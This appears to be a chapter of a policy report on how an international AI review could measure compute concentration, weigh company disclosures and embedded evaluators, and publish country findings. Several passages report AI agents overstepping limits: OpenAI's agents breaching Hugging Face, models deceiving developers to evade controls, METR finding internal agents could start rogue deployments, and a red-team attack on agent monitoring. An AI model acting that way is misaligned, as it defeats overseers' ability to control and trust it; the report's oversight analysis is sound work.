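A concentration indicator would not measure danger. If two careful companies each held half the world's compute, and a few years later ten companies each held a tenth, one of them reckless, concentration would have fallen but the world would probably be less safe. The indicator would also stay the same if total compute tripled while everyone's share remained constant.

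### How researchers count the machines

The best-known country shares, 75 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China, come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). No public register of these machines exists, so the researchers ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster" (the H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip), covering January 2019 to March 2025 in 12-day windows. A language model extracted names and chip counts from more than 20,000 web pages, which produced about 2,500 possible machines that people then checked. The researchers added systems from existing lists, and two Chinese-language analysts searched for machines in China and Hong Kong.

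A system counts if it is on a single campus and, when it started up, had at least 1 per cent of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer. The threshold rises as the leading system improves. It was below 1,000 H100s until August 2024 and had reached 2,000 by March 2025. A university's 1,500-H100 system would therefore be included if it started up in early 2024 but not in March 2025. The rule keeps the dataset focused on machines that matter for frontier training, but a small country can disappear from the data while it is still buying chips.

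The country shares are based on 470 systems, which have perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Pilz and colleagues consider the shares reliable because their data seem to cover a similar fraction of American and Chinese capacity. Coverage of individual companies ranges from about 43 per cent of Meta's chips to none of Apple's, so they do not calculate company shares.

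The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI repeated the two country figures in July 2026 but described them as shares of "the world's top 500 AI supercomputers". They are shares of the roughly 500 that the researchers found, and the data were already 16 months old. Epoch AI, which hosts the dataset, now labels it deprecated and directs users to its database of data centres, which covers only a minority of the world's compute. Epoch's newer estimates of who owns AI chips, described in *AI Chip Owners*, do not yet cover where the chips are. A review that wanted up-to-date country shares would probably have to pay for them.

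### The Herfindahl index

Economists often summarise concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

If one country has all the computing power, H is 1. If ten countries have a tenth each, H is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. Dividing 1 by H gives the number of countries with equal shares that would produce the same H, which is easier to picture than H itself.

For the two known country shares, 0.75² + 0.15² = 0.5625 + 0.0225 = 0.585. The remaining 10 per cent adds at most 0.01, and only if a single country has all of it. H is therefore between 0.585 and 0.595, equivalent to about 1.7 equal countries. (Since H can never exceed the largest share, even an index that names no country reveals that one of them has more than half.)

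That narrow range does not account for machines missing from the data. If the researchers had found 20 per cent of American capacity, 10 per cent of Chinese capacity and 15 per cent of everyone else's, the true amounts would be in the ratio 375 to 150 to 67. The American share would fall to 63 per cent, the Chinese share would rise to 25 per cent, and H would be about 0.47. If the American and Chinese coverage rates were swapped, H would be about 0.71. These are extreme cases, but printing 0.585 in a review without a range would imply far too much precision.

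The measured gap between countries also depends on the unit. AI chips can run faster by using less precise numbers, and newer chips gain more from this. In Pilz and colleagues' totals, the American machines have about 4.8 times the performance of the Chinese ones in 16-bit calculations, and 7.7 times in H100-equivalents, which credit newer chips for faster 8-bit work.

The index also measures the AI divide poorly, though many governments want a review to track it. Suppose 20 countries with no compute each gain 0.1 per cent of the world total, all from the American share. H would fall from 0.585 to about 0.555, almost exactly as much as if one rich country gained the whole 2 per cent. A count of countries above some useful minimum of compute would distinguish the two cases.

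### Company shares

Chip sales are a better basis for measuring companies' computing power than a search for machines. Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips the main designers have sold or supplied to their own data centres, then divides the total among owners using financial disclosures and analysts' estimates. The total was about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026). Some of those chips had not yet been installed, so perhaps only 12 to 16 million were running.

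Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the total, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. It puts Google's share at about a quarter and the combined share of Chinese companies at just over 5 per cent.

These figures are enough to estimate a rough Herfindahl index. Google contributes 0.25² = 0.0625. Meta has about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, or 11.5 per cent, and contributes 0.013. That leaves 34.5 per cent for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. If those three have equal shares, they add about 0.04, and the index is roughly 0.12 as long as every other owner is small. The most uneven split that fits Epoch's ranking of the largest owners gives about 0.17.

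The world's compute looks as concentrated as it would be if six to nine companies held equal shares. Measured by country, the equivalent number is only 1.7, mostly because several of the large rival companies are American. The company figure might not worry a competition authority much, but Kenya's foreign ministry would probably pay more attention to the country figure.

China's 15 per cent share is of machines located in China in a sample from March 2025, while its 5 per cent share is of chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of that year, so comparing the two does not show whether China's share fell. Epoch does think China's share of ownership has fallen, but its estimate leaves out smuggled chips, which other researchers put at more than 100,000 in 2024. Even if they were all H100s, 100,000 chips would add only about a tenth to a Chinese total of roughly a million.

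### What makes compute national

An American company might own a data centre in Germany and rent its Nvidia chips to a French start-up. Germany can inspect the building and cut off the electricity. The United States has legal power over the owner and can restrict exports of future chips. France has a developer that can train models for as long as the lease lasts. All three countries could reasonably count the same chips as their own in a national report.

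Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, divide compute sovereignty into three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the data centres' owners, and the nationality of the chip suppliers. They studied nine cloud providers that together hold about 70 per cent of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they counted 225 cloud regions (clusters of large data centres), 132 of which had AI chips. Those 132 were in 33 countries, only 24 of which had facilities for training AI. The count shows how many countries host any of these providers' AI chips, but it does not measure capacity, since a small cluster counts the same as a huge one.

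H by owner's nationality is uncertain because Epoch has no full breakdown of who owns 24 per cent of the computing power. The five big American companies have 71 per cent and Chinese companies about 5. H would be about 0.51 if none of the rest were American-owned and about 0.9 if all of it were.

The supply of chips is even more concentrated. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia supplied 65.5 per cent of the new computing power from the five main designers, according to Voronoi, a data-visualisation site. Google followed with about 22 per cent, mostly for its own use, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei each had 5 per cent or less. H is therefore about 0.48 by designer and, because four of the five are American, about 0.94 by designer's country. A government that builds its own data centre may therefore still need American permission to fill it with chips. Stanford HAI finds a similar limit in the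 "sovereign" AI services that American companies sell to foreign governments. These services can give a country more control at home, but they often change the form of its dependence on foreign suppliers without ending it.

Renting adds a fourth level, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Ownership data therefore show little of the compute available to two of the most important developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.6 million. The ranges are wide, with DeepMind's running from 1.0 to 2.5 million, so it is unclear whether OpenAI or DeepMind was using more.

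Among these five alone, H is 0.22, the same as for about 4.5 developers with equal shares. The five together probably used less than half of the world's running compute, and nobody has a full breakdown of the rest.

| What the index divides up | Largest share | H | Equal holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines found, by country (March 2025) | United States, 75% | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Chips owned, by company (end of 2025) | Google, 25% | 0.12–0.17 | 6–9 |
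| Chips owned, by owner's nationality (end of 2025) | United States, 71–95% | 0.51–0.9 | 1.1–2 |
| Compute used by five leading developers (December 2025) | OpenAI, 28% | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| New chips, by designer (late 2025) | Nvidia, 66% | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| New chips, by designer's country (late 2025) | United States, 97% | 0.94 | 1.1 |

These indices can also change independently. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The deal changed who used the machines but not who owned them, where they were or whose chips they contained.

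The use of compute may become concentrated quickly. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world total triples. They would have about 40 per cent after two and a half years and 80 per cent within five. If the two stayed equal in size, their contribution to H would rise from 0.02 to 0.32, even if the owners' shares never changed. Epoch doubts that growth at this pace can last.

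A review should therefore choose the measure of concentration that fits its question. Concentration in developers' use of compute is the closest guide to who could train a frontier model, although a count of organisations with enough compute would be better than any index. Concentration among chip owners matters most for a rule about renting out chips, and concentration among chip designers matters most for questions about dependence. A single "compute concentration score" would not help with any of these questions.

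### Why people read the same figures in opposite ways

High concentration helps people who worry about dangerous models, because it makes oversight feasible. Frontier training happens in a few enormous buildings, whereas climate negotiators have to deal with emissions from almost every economic activity in every country. These buildings are difficult to hide. Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 households. A rule that made five companies check who rents large numbers of chips would cover 71 per cent of the world's compute. Two countries host about 90 per cent of the capacity in Pilz and colleagues' dataset. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments could require companies to report their largest systems, and that better information about other countries' compute could help verify a future agreement.

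This argument is strong for training a model but weaker once the model is trained. Someone who steals a model's weights needs far fewer chips to run it than its developer needed to train it. The rule would also leave out 29 per cent of the world's compute, or about 5.8 million H100-equivalents. That is more than three times what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Much of it is split among many owners, which makes it harder to use for a frontier model but also harder to inspect.

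The opposing argument is about power, since a country that relies on a few foreign companies for AI can lose access because of a price rise, a sanction or a change of government elsewhere. The United States, for example, has restricted exports of AI chips to China since 2022. Even close allies are exposed. The Oxford Internet Institute notes that Britain's intelligence agencies GCHQ and MI5 reportedly keep secrets on Amazon's cloud. The UN's scientific panel warns that concentrated AI capabilities could enable authoritarian capture and weaken democratic accountability. It says most countries depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or fully adapt.

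Concentration also weakens oversight, even though it may leave regulators with only a handful of companies to watch. Companies' share of the AI supercomputing power in Pilz and colleagues' dataset rose from about 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, and companies publish less about their machines than governments and universities do. Universities have traditionally provided independent scrutiny, but renting more than a few thousand chips is often too expensive for them. Their share of large-scale models fell from about 65 per cent in 2012 to 10 per cent in 2023, according to a study Pilz and colleagues cite. Regulators will also struggle if the companies they oversee employ nearly everyone who understands the technology.

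Spreading frontier-scale compute widely would address some of the complaints about concentrated power, but it would also create more developers to oversee. Widening access for researchers involves much less of a trade-off. Giving 100 universities and safety institutes 5,000 H100s each would take 500,000 chips, or 2.5 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025. Each would still have far fewer than the 600,000 or more that each of the five leading developers was using. This would greatly help independent testing, though it would barely reduce the power of the largest owners.

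Whether concentration helps or harms depends largely on whether anyone can hold those owners to account. A review should therefore publish, next to the concentration figures, the share of the world's compute whose owners must report their largest systems to a public authority. If the five biggest owners kept their 71 per cent, the safety argument would be weak if that reporting share stayed at 10 per cent and much stronger if it rose to 70 per cent.

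## Dependence on company disclosures and independent trackers

A public authority that receives reports from data-centre owners still has to trust that the reports are accurate, and an AI review would have the same problem with most of its indicators. Developers know how many agent runs they make, which safeguards failed and how much of their research AI now does. Governments mostly depend on developers to tell them, a situation economists call an information asymmetry.

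The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI attributes this dependence partly to a shortage of skill. Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and the institutions that could do it independently "remain embryonic". Most governments therefore couldn't interpret companies' files even if they had full access to them. The panel also notes that leading developers have begun to restrict the release of models that exceed the developers' own risk thresholds. This may be prudent, but outsiders can't test a withheld model without the developer's permission.

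### One figure traced to its origin

The November estimate that Anthropic's capability scores are rising 1.9 times as fast as before comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the result of an 11-week investigation. Most of the steps behind the estimate took place at Anthropic.

| Step | Who took it | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
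| Train the models | Anthropic | Nothing about the unreleased ones |
| Supply the benchmark scores | Anthropic | Scores of released models only |
| Combine the scores into an index | Anthropic, with its own version of Epoch AI's index | The method of Epoch's original |
| Estimate the change of pace | METR | The estimate and its range |
| Decide which evidence to withhold | Anthropic | METR's description of what is missing |

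Four of the five steps depend on data from Anthropic. The published range accounts for noise in the scores, but not for the possibility that some are wrong or missing. Nothing suggests that Anthropic supplied false scores, and METR could question Anthropic's staff, but readers still have to trust the company's data.

They also have to trust METR's conclusion that AI caused most of the acceleration and that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR was free to disclose the redactions and to list what it couldn't discuss.

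Another number in the assessment is much weaker. According to The Indian Express, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR got this figure from informal polls and interviews, so it is an average of employees' guesses about how long their work would otherwise have taken.

METR's access revealed uncertainty that the public documents had obscured. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks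 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A stocktake that copied the public sentence would have recorded "below 2" without showing how close the estimate was to two or that the true figure might be higher.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

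The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023, is the best-known measure of how much companies disclose. Its 100 indicators, each worth a point, cover the data, labour and compute that go into a model, the model itself, and what happens once people use it. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13. They asked companies to report on their own practices, gathered the information themselves for six that didn't, and let companies respond during the scoring.

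The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in the latest edition, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use their models and the effects of that use. Several of these figures would be useful in a review, especially the amount of use, which is needed to calculate incident rates.

Both the rise and the fall partly reflect changes in how the index was compiled. In 2024 the researchers began to require reports from companies, which made new information public on 16.6 indicators on average. In 2025 they added new companies, replaced many indicators and, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains, made several others harder to satisfy. Without xAI and Midjourney, both newly added, the 2025 average would rise to about 45.5, so the change of companies explains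 only part of the fall.

Some of the decline is real and can't be explained by changes to the scoring rules. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. To separate the real decline from the effect of the new rules, the researchers would need to score a few companies under both the old and new indicators.

The index measures disclosure, so a company can score well by describing a bad practice in full. Its compilers disclose that one of them, Kevin Klyman, joined Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores, and that a colleague reviewed his contributions.

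### What the law compels

Laws in the European Union, California and New York now require some disclosure. The EU column includes the code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Developers publish | A summary of training data; some safety summaries | A safety framework; a report with each new frontier model | Their safety protocols |
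| Regulators alone receive | Technical documents; under the code, full safety frameworks and model reports | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |

An international body could read whatever developers publish but would have more trouble getting unpublished information. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law and allows its Office of Emergency Services to share them with state and federal officials, but it doesn't mention international bodies. From 2027, the office must publish anonymised totals each year. The EU can share confidential information with foreign regulators under a confidentiality agreement, but the UN panel isn't a regulator.

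An international review could therefore expect at most anonymous totals soon, and it couldn't simply add them up. A developer might report the same break-in to regulators in the EU, California and New York, and it would then be counted three times. Reviewers couldn't remove the duplicates from anonymous totals. The problem grows as more states pass their own laws, as Illinois has with SB 315. A shared reference number for each incident would solve this without identifying the company.

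The definitions also leave gaps. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents injured nobody, so it would have to qualify under another clause. The most likely one covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but it also requires evidence of a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The number of incidents reported in California could therefore stay at zero even in a year with serious break-ins.

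Lawsuits may reveal more than reporting duties do. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is the plaintiff's allegation, so a review shouldn't record 80 as an established count. It could list the figure as a disputed claim and update the entry if a court tests the evidence.

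### Who pays the trackers, and who lets them in

Independent trackers fill some of the gap. METR is currently well funded, having raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its *Updates*. But Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, sees money as the main problem for evaluators as a group, because nobody has settled who should pay them (CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026)).

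Epoch AI shows why a tracker's funding source matters. OpenAI paid Epoch to develop FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of the original problems. Epoch admitted in January 2025 that it should have disclosed this sooner. A review that quotes an OpenAI model's FrontierMath score should state the connection beside it, even though the arrangement doesn't prove that any score is wrong.

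Access is probably a bigger weakness for METR than money, because METR, like the British institute, needs a developer's consent to test unreleased models. If a developer declined the next request, METR's published series would lack the figure readers most needed.

The incident databases depend much less on companies because they draw mainly on news stories. If one closed, volunteers could copy its entries and keep adding to them, although new editors might include different incidents. METR's time-horizon measurements would be harder to continue. A successor would need the secret tasks, records of how long skilled people took to complete them, and the software that runs the models. It would also have to negotiate access with each developer again.

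An official review should therefore pay for a second organisation to hold copies of the tasks and code, and to repeat a few measurements each year. This backup would cost little, but each extra copy increases the risk of theft. In 2026, attackers stole a METR key for using public models and, in a separate incident, probed its public systems. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information.

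### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same and to give the evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies then signed the White House accord, which also calls for outside evaluators.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving such access. The team's six researchers have company laptops, office space and tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can't block their publications and can ask for removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture details. METR may say whether it thinks a removal was justified.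 These terms are much better than those for the November assessment, a separate project that started earlier, which let Anthropic redact anything not already public.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit, needs permission to publish its results. Anthropic directly funds the evaluation work of Accenture, a consulting firm, and the two have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports on an open letter in which evaluators object to this kind of tie. Their objection is reasonable, because a finding that drove away Anthropic's customers could also drive away some of Accenture's.

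OpenAI followed on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's evaluators. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' controls. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (a stage of training in which models learn from rewards) and can set its own priorities within it. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so a stocktake shouldn't count its presence as independent checking.

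Apollo's access is narrower than an employee's. It may examine only agreed claims, models and periods, and may have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved. OpenAI can withhold information for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined.

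Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise. He is right going by the published terms, though OpenAI may well be keeping the vaguer promise in the accord.

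Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If evaluators hear less from staff next year, the reason may be fear rather than having less to report.

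Even a short visit can reveal weaknesses. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and discovered new vulnerabilities. But a visit covers only one period. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter and clear routes for raising urgent concerns. A pilot of six weeks or four months is well short of that, so reviewers should record whether a developer has evaluators, how long their access lasts and what its limits are.

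### The case for secrecy

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information private. Anthropic points out that some safety information would help malicious actors, and that details of compute and training are commercially sensitive. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish also cited commercial sensitivity in defending the redactions in METR's assessment. He added that explaining exactly what had sped up Anthropic's research would risk showing others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

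The argument for withholding information is strong for training methods and for working attacks on safeguards. It is much weaker for the number of incidents or the number of days testers had with a model, because nobody can use those to build a better model. But the company decides which category a fact belongs to, and it can honestly believe that an embarrassing fact is also sensitive. A third party with security clearance could review disputed redactions. Without such a reviewer, the fairest arrangement is probably METR's, which lets the evaluator reveal that something is missing and how much its conclusions depended on it.

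### Remedies for a stocktake

A standard reporting template would mainly make companies' figures easier to compare, and would not prove that they are true. If every developer counted agent runs and serious incidents in the same way, reviewers could add the figures up. Developers might welcome a form that regulators in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany all accepted. The transparency index suggests that asking for standard reports gets results, but that voluntary requests miss some of the most important companies. Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI were among the six companies whose information the researchers had to gather themselves in 2025.

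Blank answers are useful data if reviewers publish them. Suppose reviewers ask ten developers whether outsiders tested their latest model. Five say yes, two say no and three don't answer. Dividing five by the seven who answered gives 71 per cent, but this assumes that the other three resemble them, when they may well be less likely to have had outside testing. Reviewers should report that between five and eight of the ten had outside testing, and name the three that didn't answer. They should also list the reasons, because a security rule may prevent one developer from answering while another ignores the request. Some companies will answer vaguely to avoid being named, so reviewers need to decide beforehand what counts as an answer.

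Each figure should also carry a grade for its source, based on the weakest step the figure depends on. One possible scale has four levels.

| Grade | Origin of the figure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Outsiders measured it, and others could repeat the measurement | A benchmark score for a public model |
| B | Outsiders measured it with private access | The stress test of OpenAI's agent monitoring |
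| C | Outsiders analysed data that the company supplied | Anthropic's 1.9-fold acceleration |
| D | The company or its staff reported it | The 12-fold productivity gain |

On this scale, METR's involvement doesn't raise the productivity figure above a D, because the evidence is still what employees believe about themselves. The grades don't measure how useful an indicator is. The benchmark score gets an A even if the test is saturated, and a D-grade figure may be the only evidence available on the most important question. Reviewers should publish low-graded figures with their grades, since omitting them would push the review towards whatever is easiest to check from outside.

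Requiring two independent sources for every indicator would exclude nearly everything about internal AI use. Reports can also appear independent when they share a source. Several news outlets and commentators reported the twofold acceleration, but all of them relied on the same METR assessment of the same Anthropic data. Sources are independent only if they obtained the evidence separately. A second source should raise a figure's grade instead of being a requirement, and reviewers should first check where both sources got the figure.

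Confidential submission has a precedent. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information that they would not have published individually, and METR wrote a single public assessment. It found that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments (copies running without permission), but couldn't make them very robust. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

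A published total can reveal individual companies' figures when only a few contribute. If three developers report 25, 10 and 5 incidents, the total is 40, and the first developer can work out that its rivals had 15 between them. If the third drops out the next year and the others' counts don't change, the total falls to 35 and anyone can guess that the third had reported 5. Statistical offices avoid this by withholding totals that have too few contributors or one dominant one. An AI review could require at least five contributors and combine several quarters when it has fewer, though this would delay news of a bad quarter. It should also let an auditor compare a random sample of submissions with the companies' own logs, because the public is unlikely to catch a developer that under-reports confidential figures.

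## Findings about the world or findings about countries

Governments dislike exposure as much as companies do. The climate stocktake avoids exposing them by publishing only collective findings, such as "The world is cutting emissions too slowly," which describe the world as a whole and name no country. A country-specific finding, such as "Country X will miss its target," assesses a named country's performance. An AI review would have to choose between the two kinds or combine them, and the subjects of its findings would be harder to keep anonymous because there are so few of them.

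### The collective rule in the Paris Agreement

The stocktake covers only collective progress. Article 14 requires it to be "facilitative", as the UNFCCC restated in 2025, meaning it should help governments rather than judge them.

The rule fits the pledges, because governments set their own targets. If a UN process graded those targets, governments would be answering to a standard set by others. C2ES sees the same tension between top-down pressure and bottom-up national effort in the disputes over how to follow up on the first stocktake. Judging that one country had done too little would also require a formula for fair shares, which negotiators have never agreed on.

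Governments are still wary. When they adopted adaptation indicators in 2025, they emphasised that these were voluntary, "non-punitive", "global in nature" and respectful of national sovereignty, according to the decision published by the UNFCCC. They would probably want at least as much reassurance about AI.

The Paris Agreement has a separate process for reviewing individual countries. Governments adopted the rules for this process and for the stocktake in 2018, in separate decisions listed in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties*. Every two years, each country reports its emissions and its progress towards its pledge. Experts check the report and publish a list of things to improve, and other governments can question the country in an open session. A compliance committee can take up cases where a country submits no pledge or no report, but it can't impose a penalty. The experts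 may not judge whether a pledge is ambitious enough, which leaves outside groups such as Climate Action Tracker to tell a country that its pledge is too weak.

### The charts that governments removed in 2014

A finding can cause trouble without naming a country. In April 2014, delegates from 107 governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of an IPCC report on cutting emissions. The full report had more than 2,000 pages, and the summary had 33. Governments accept the full report as a whole but approve the summary line by line. Delegates propose changes to a sentence, the authors check the new wording against the evidence, and discussion continues until no country objects.

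Chris Field, who co-chaired another part of the IPCC's work, said that scientists can move findings into or out of the summary, but governments can only move them out (Associated Press, *UN climate report balances science and politics*, 2014).

The Berlin draft sorted countries into four World Bank income groups. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014), the drafters told delegates that income was the most important determinant of emissions among the indicators they had assessed. They chose four groups to make countries as similar as possible within each group and as different as possible between groups.

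*IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics* (Pidcock, 2014) explains that the draft showed industrialised countries' emissions had begun to level off in the previous decade, while those of upper-middle-income countries had grown rapidly. Governments were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement. Emerging economies didn't want others to cite their recent emissions growth against them, and rich countries were uneasy about any emphasis on their share of historical emissions.

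A smaller group of delegates and authors argued about the categories for three days. Some objections were plainly political, but at least one was statistical and fairly good. Opponents pointed out that countries move between income groups, so grouping them by their income at one date can bias the trend.

In an invented example, six poor countries each emit 100 million tonnes in 2000. Three of them industrialise, and by 2010 they emit 300 million tonnes each and count as upper-middle-income. A chart that groups countries by their 2010 income shows emissions tripling in the upper-middle group and staying flat in the low-income group. A chart that uses 2000 income puts all six countries in the low-income group and shows its emissions doubling. Both charts are accurate, but only the first makes a newly industrialised country look like part of a problem group. Both versions could have been published.

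They offered instead to keep roughly the same four groups and use the word "income" only in a footnote, but that failed too. On the Friday evening, co-chair Ottmar Edenhofer told delegates that there was no consensus, and they agreed to delete four figures. Three of these used income groups, and the fourth used regions, which several of the objectors had said they preferred. Delegates also cut the accompanying text and two references to chapters of the full report that used the income groups.

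Germany then tried to restore a sentence from an earlier draft stating that ten countries accounted for about 70 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry in 2010. The sentence did not name the countries, but governments could not agree on it either.

The charts stayed in the full report and its technical summary, which governments could not edit. Raman (2014) reports in *Developing countries express reservations over IPCC Report* that twelve developing countries recorded reservations that covered the income groups. Saudi Arabia declared that it would not consider itself bound by the groupings. This outcome seems tolerable because readers could see both the data and the objections.

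### What the authors said afterwards

Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist, had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, and his part of the summary fared even worse. In *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (Stavins, 2014), he reported that delegates began work on it at about 11 p.m. with two hours to agree on wording, and removed almost 75 per cent of the text. Several of them, perhaps most, were climate negotiators, so the IPCC was asking them to approve an assessment of their own negotiations. Stavins called this an irreconcilable conflict of interest and blamed the structure of the process rather than the delegates.

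Edenhofer and his two co-chairs replied in the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)* (2014) that the final text remained scientifically credible because the authors had also agreed to it. They are right about the text that was kept, but an accurate summary can still omit the findings readers most need.

Other authors disagreed about the remedy. David Victor, who had worked on the deleted material, thought that bodies that need consensus handle politically difficult subjects very badly and that earlier talks with governments wouldn't have helped. He told Howard (2014), in *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies*, that almost none of the 38,000 comments on the drafts had hinted at the coming fight. The comments archived by the IPCC do include a complaint that income groups would mislead policymakers as countries moved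 between them. Navroz Dubash and two colleagues wanted scientists and governments to talk more and earlier. They also defended government approval because it gives the summary a weight that ordinary technical reports lack.

Dubash's remedy would suit an AI review if governments agreed on any country groups when they agreed on the indicators, before anyone had results. They might not agree on any groups, but the experts would at least know that before drawing the charts. The experts should also publish the underlying tables under their own names, with governments' objections attached.

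### Reviews that name countries

Governments do accept country-specific findings in some fields. The UN Human Rights Council has run its Universal Periodic Review of every member state since 2008. The World Health Organization (WHO) began its Joint External Evaluations in 2016 to check how well countries can detect and respond to outbreaks. They supplement the International Health Regulations, which only require countries to report on themselves each year.

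| | Universal Periodic Review | Joint External Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Other governments, using a report from the country, one from UN human rights bodies and one from campaign groups and others | The country first, then a visiting team of foreign and international experts |
| Who consents | Every UN member is due for review, but the country chooses which recommendations to support | The country must ask for an evaluation |
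| What the public sees | The three reports, each recommendation with the name of the government that made it, and the country's response | A report with a score from 1 to 5 for each capacity |

Both reviews name the country but leave it some control. In the human rights review, a government can decline to support a recommendation but can't delete it, so the public can see that, say, Norway asked for a change and the government under review would not promise it. The weakness is that the assessors are governments too, so allies can use their speaking time for praise.

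Health evaluators have more expertise and less political interest in the result. They discuss the scores with the country's own specialists, which helps correct errors but gives the hosts a chance to argue for a better score. An AI version could send a team to check whether a government has a plan for a serious incident, a working system for reporting incidents and staff who can assess a model. These are questions about the government, so the team could answer them without seeing any company's secrets.

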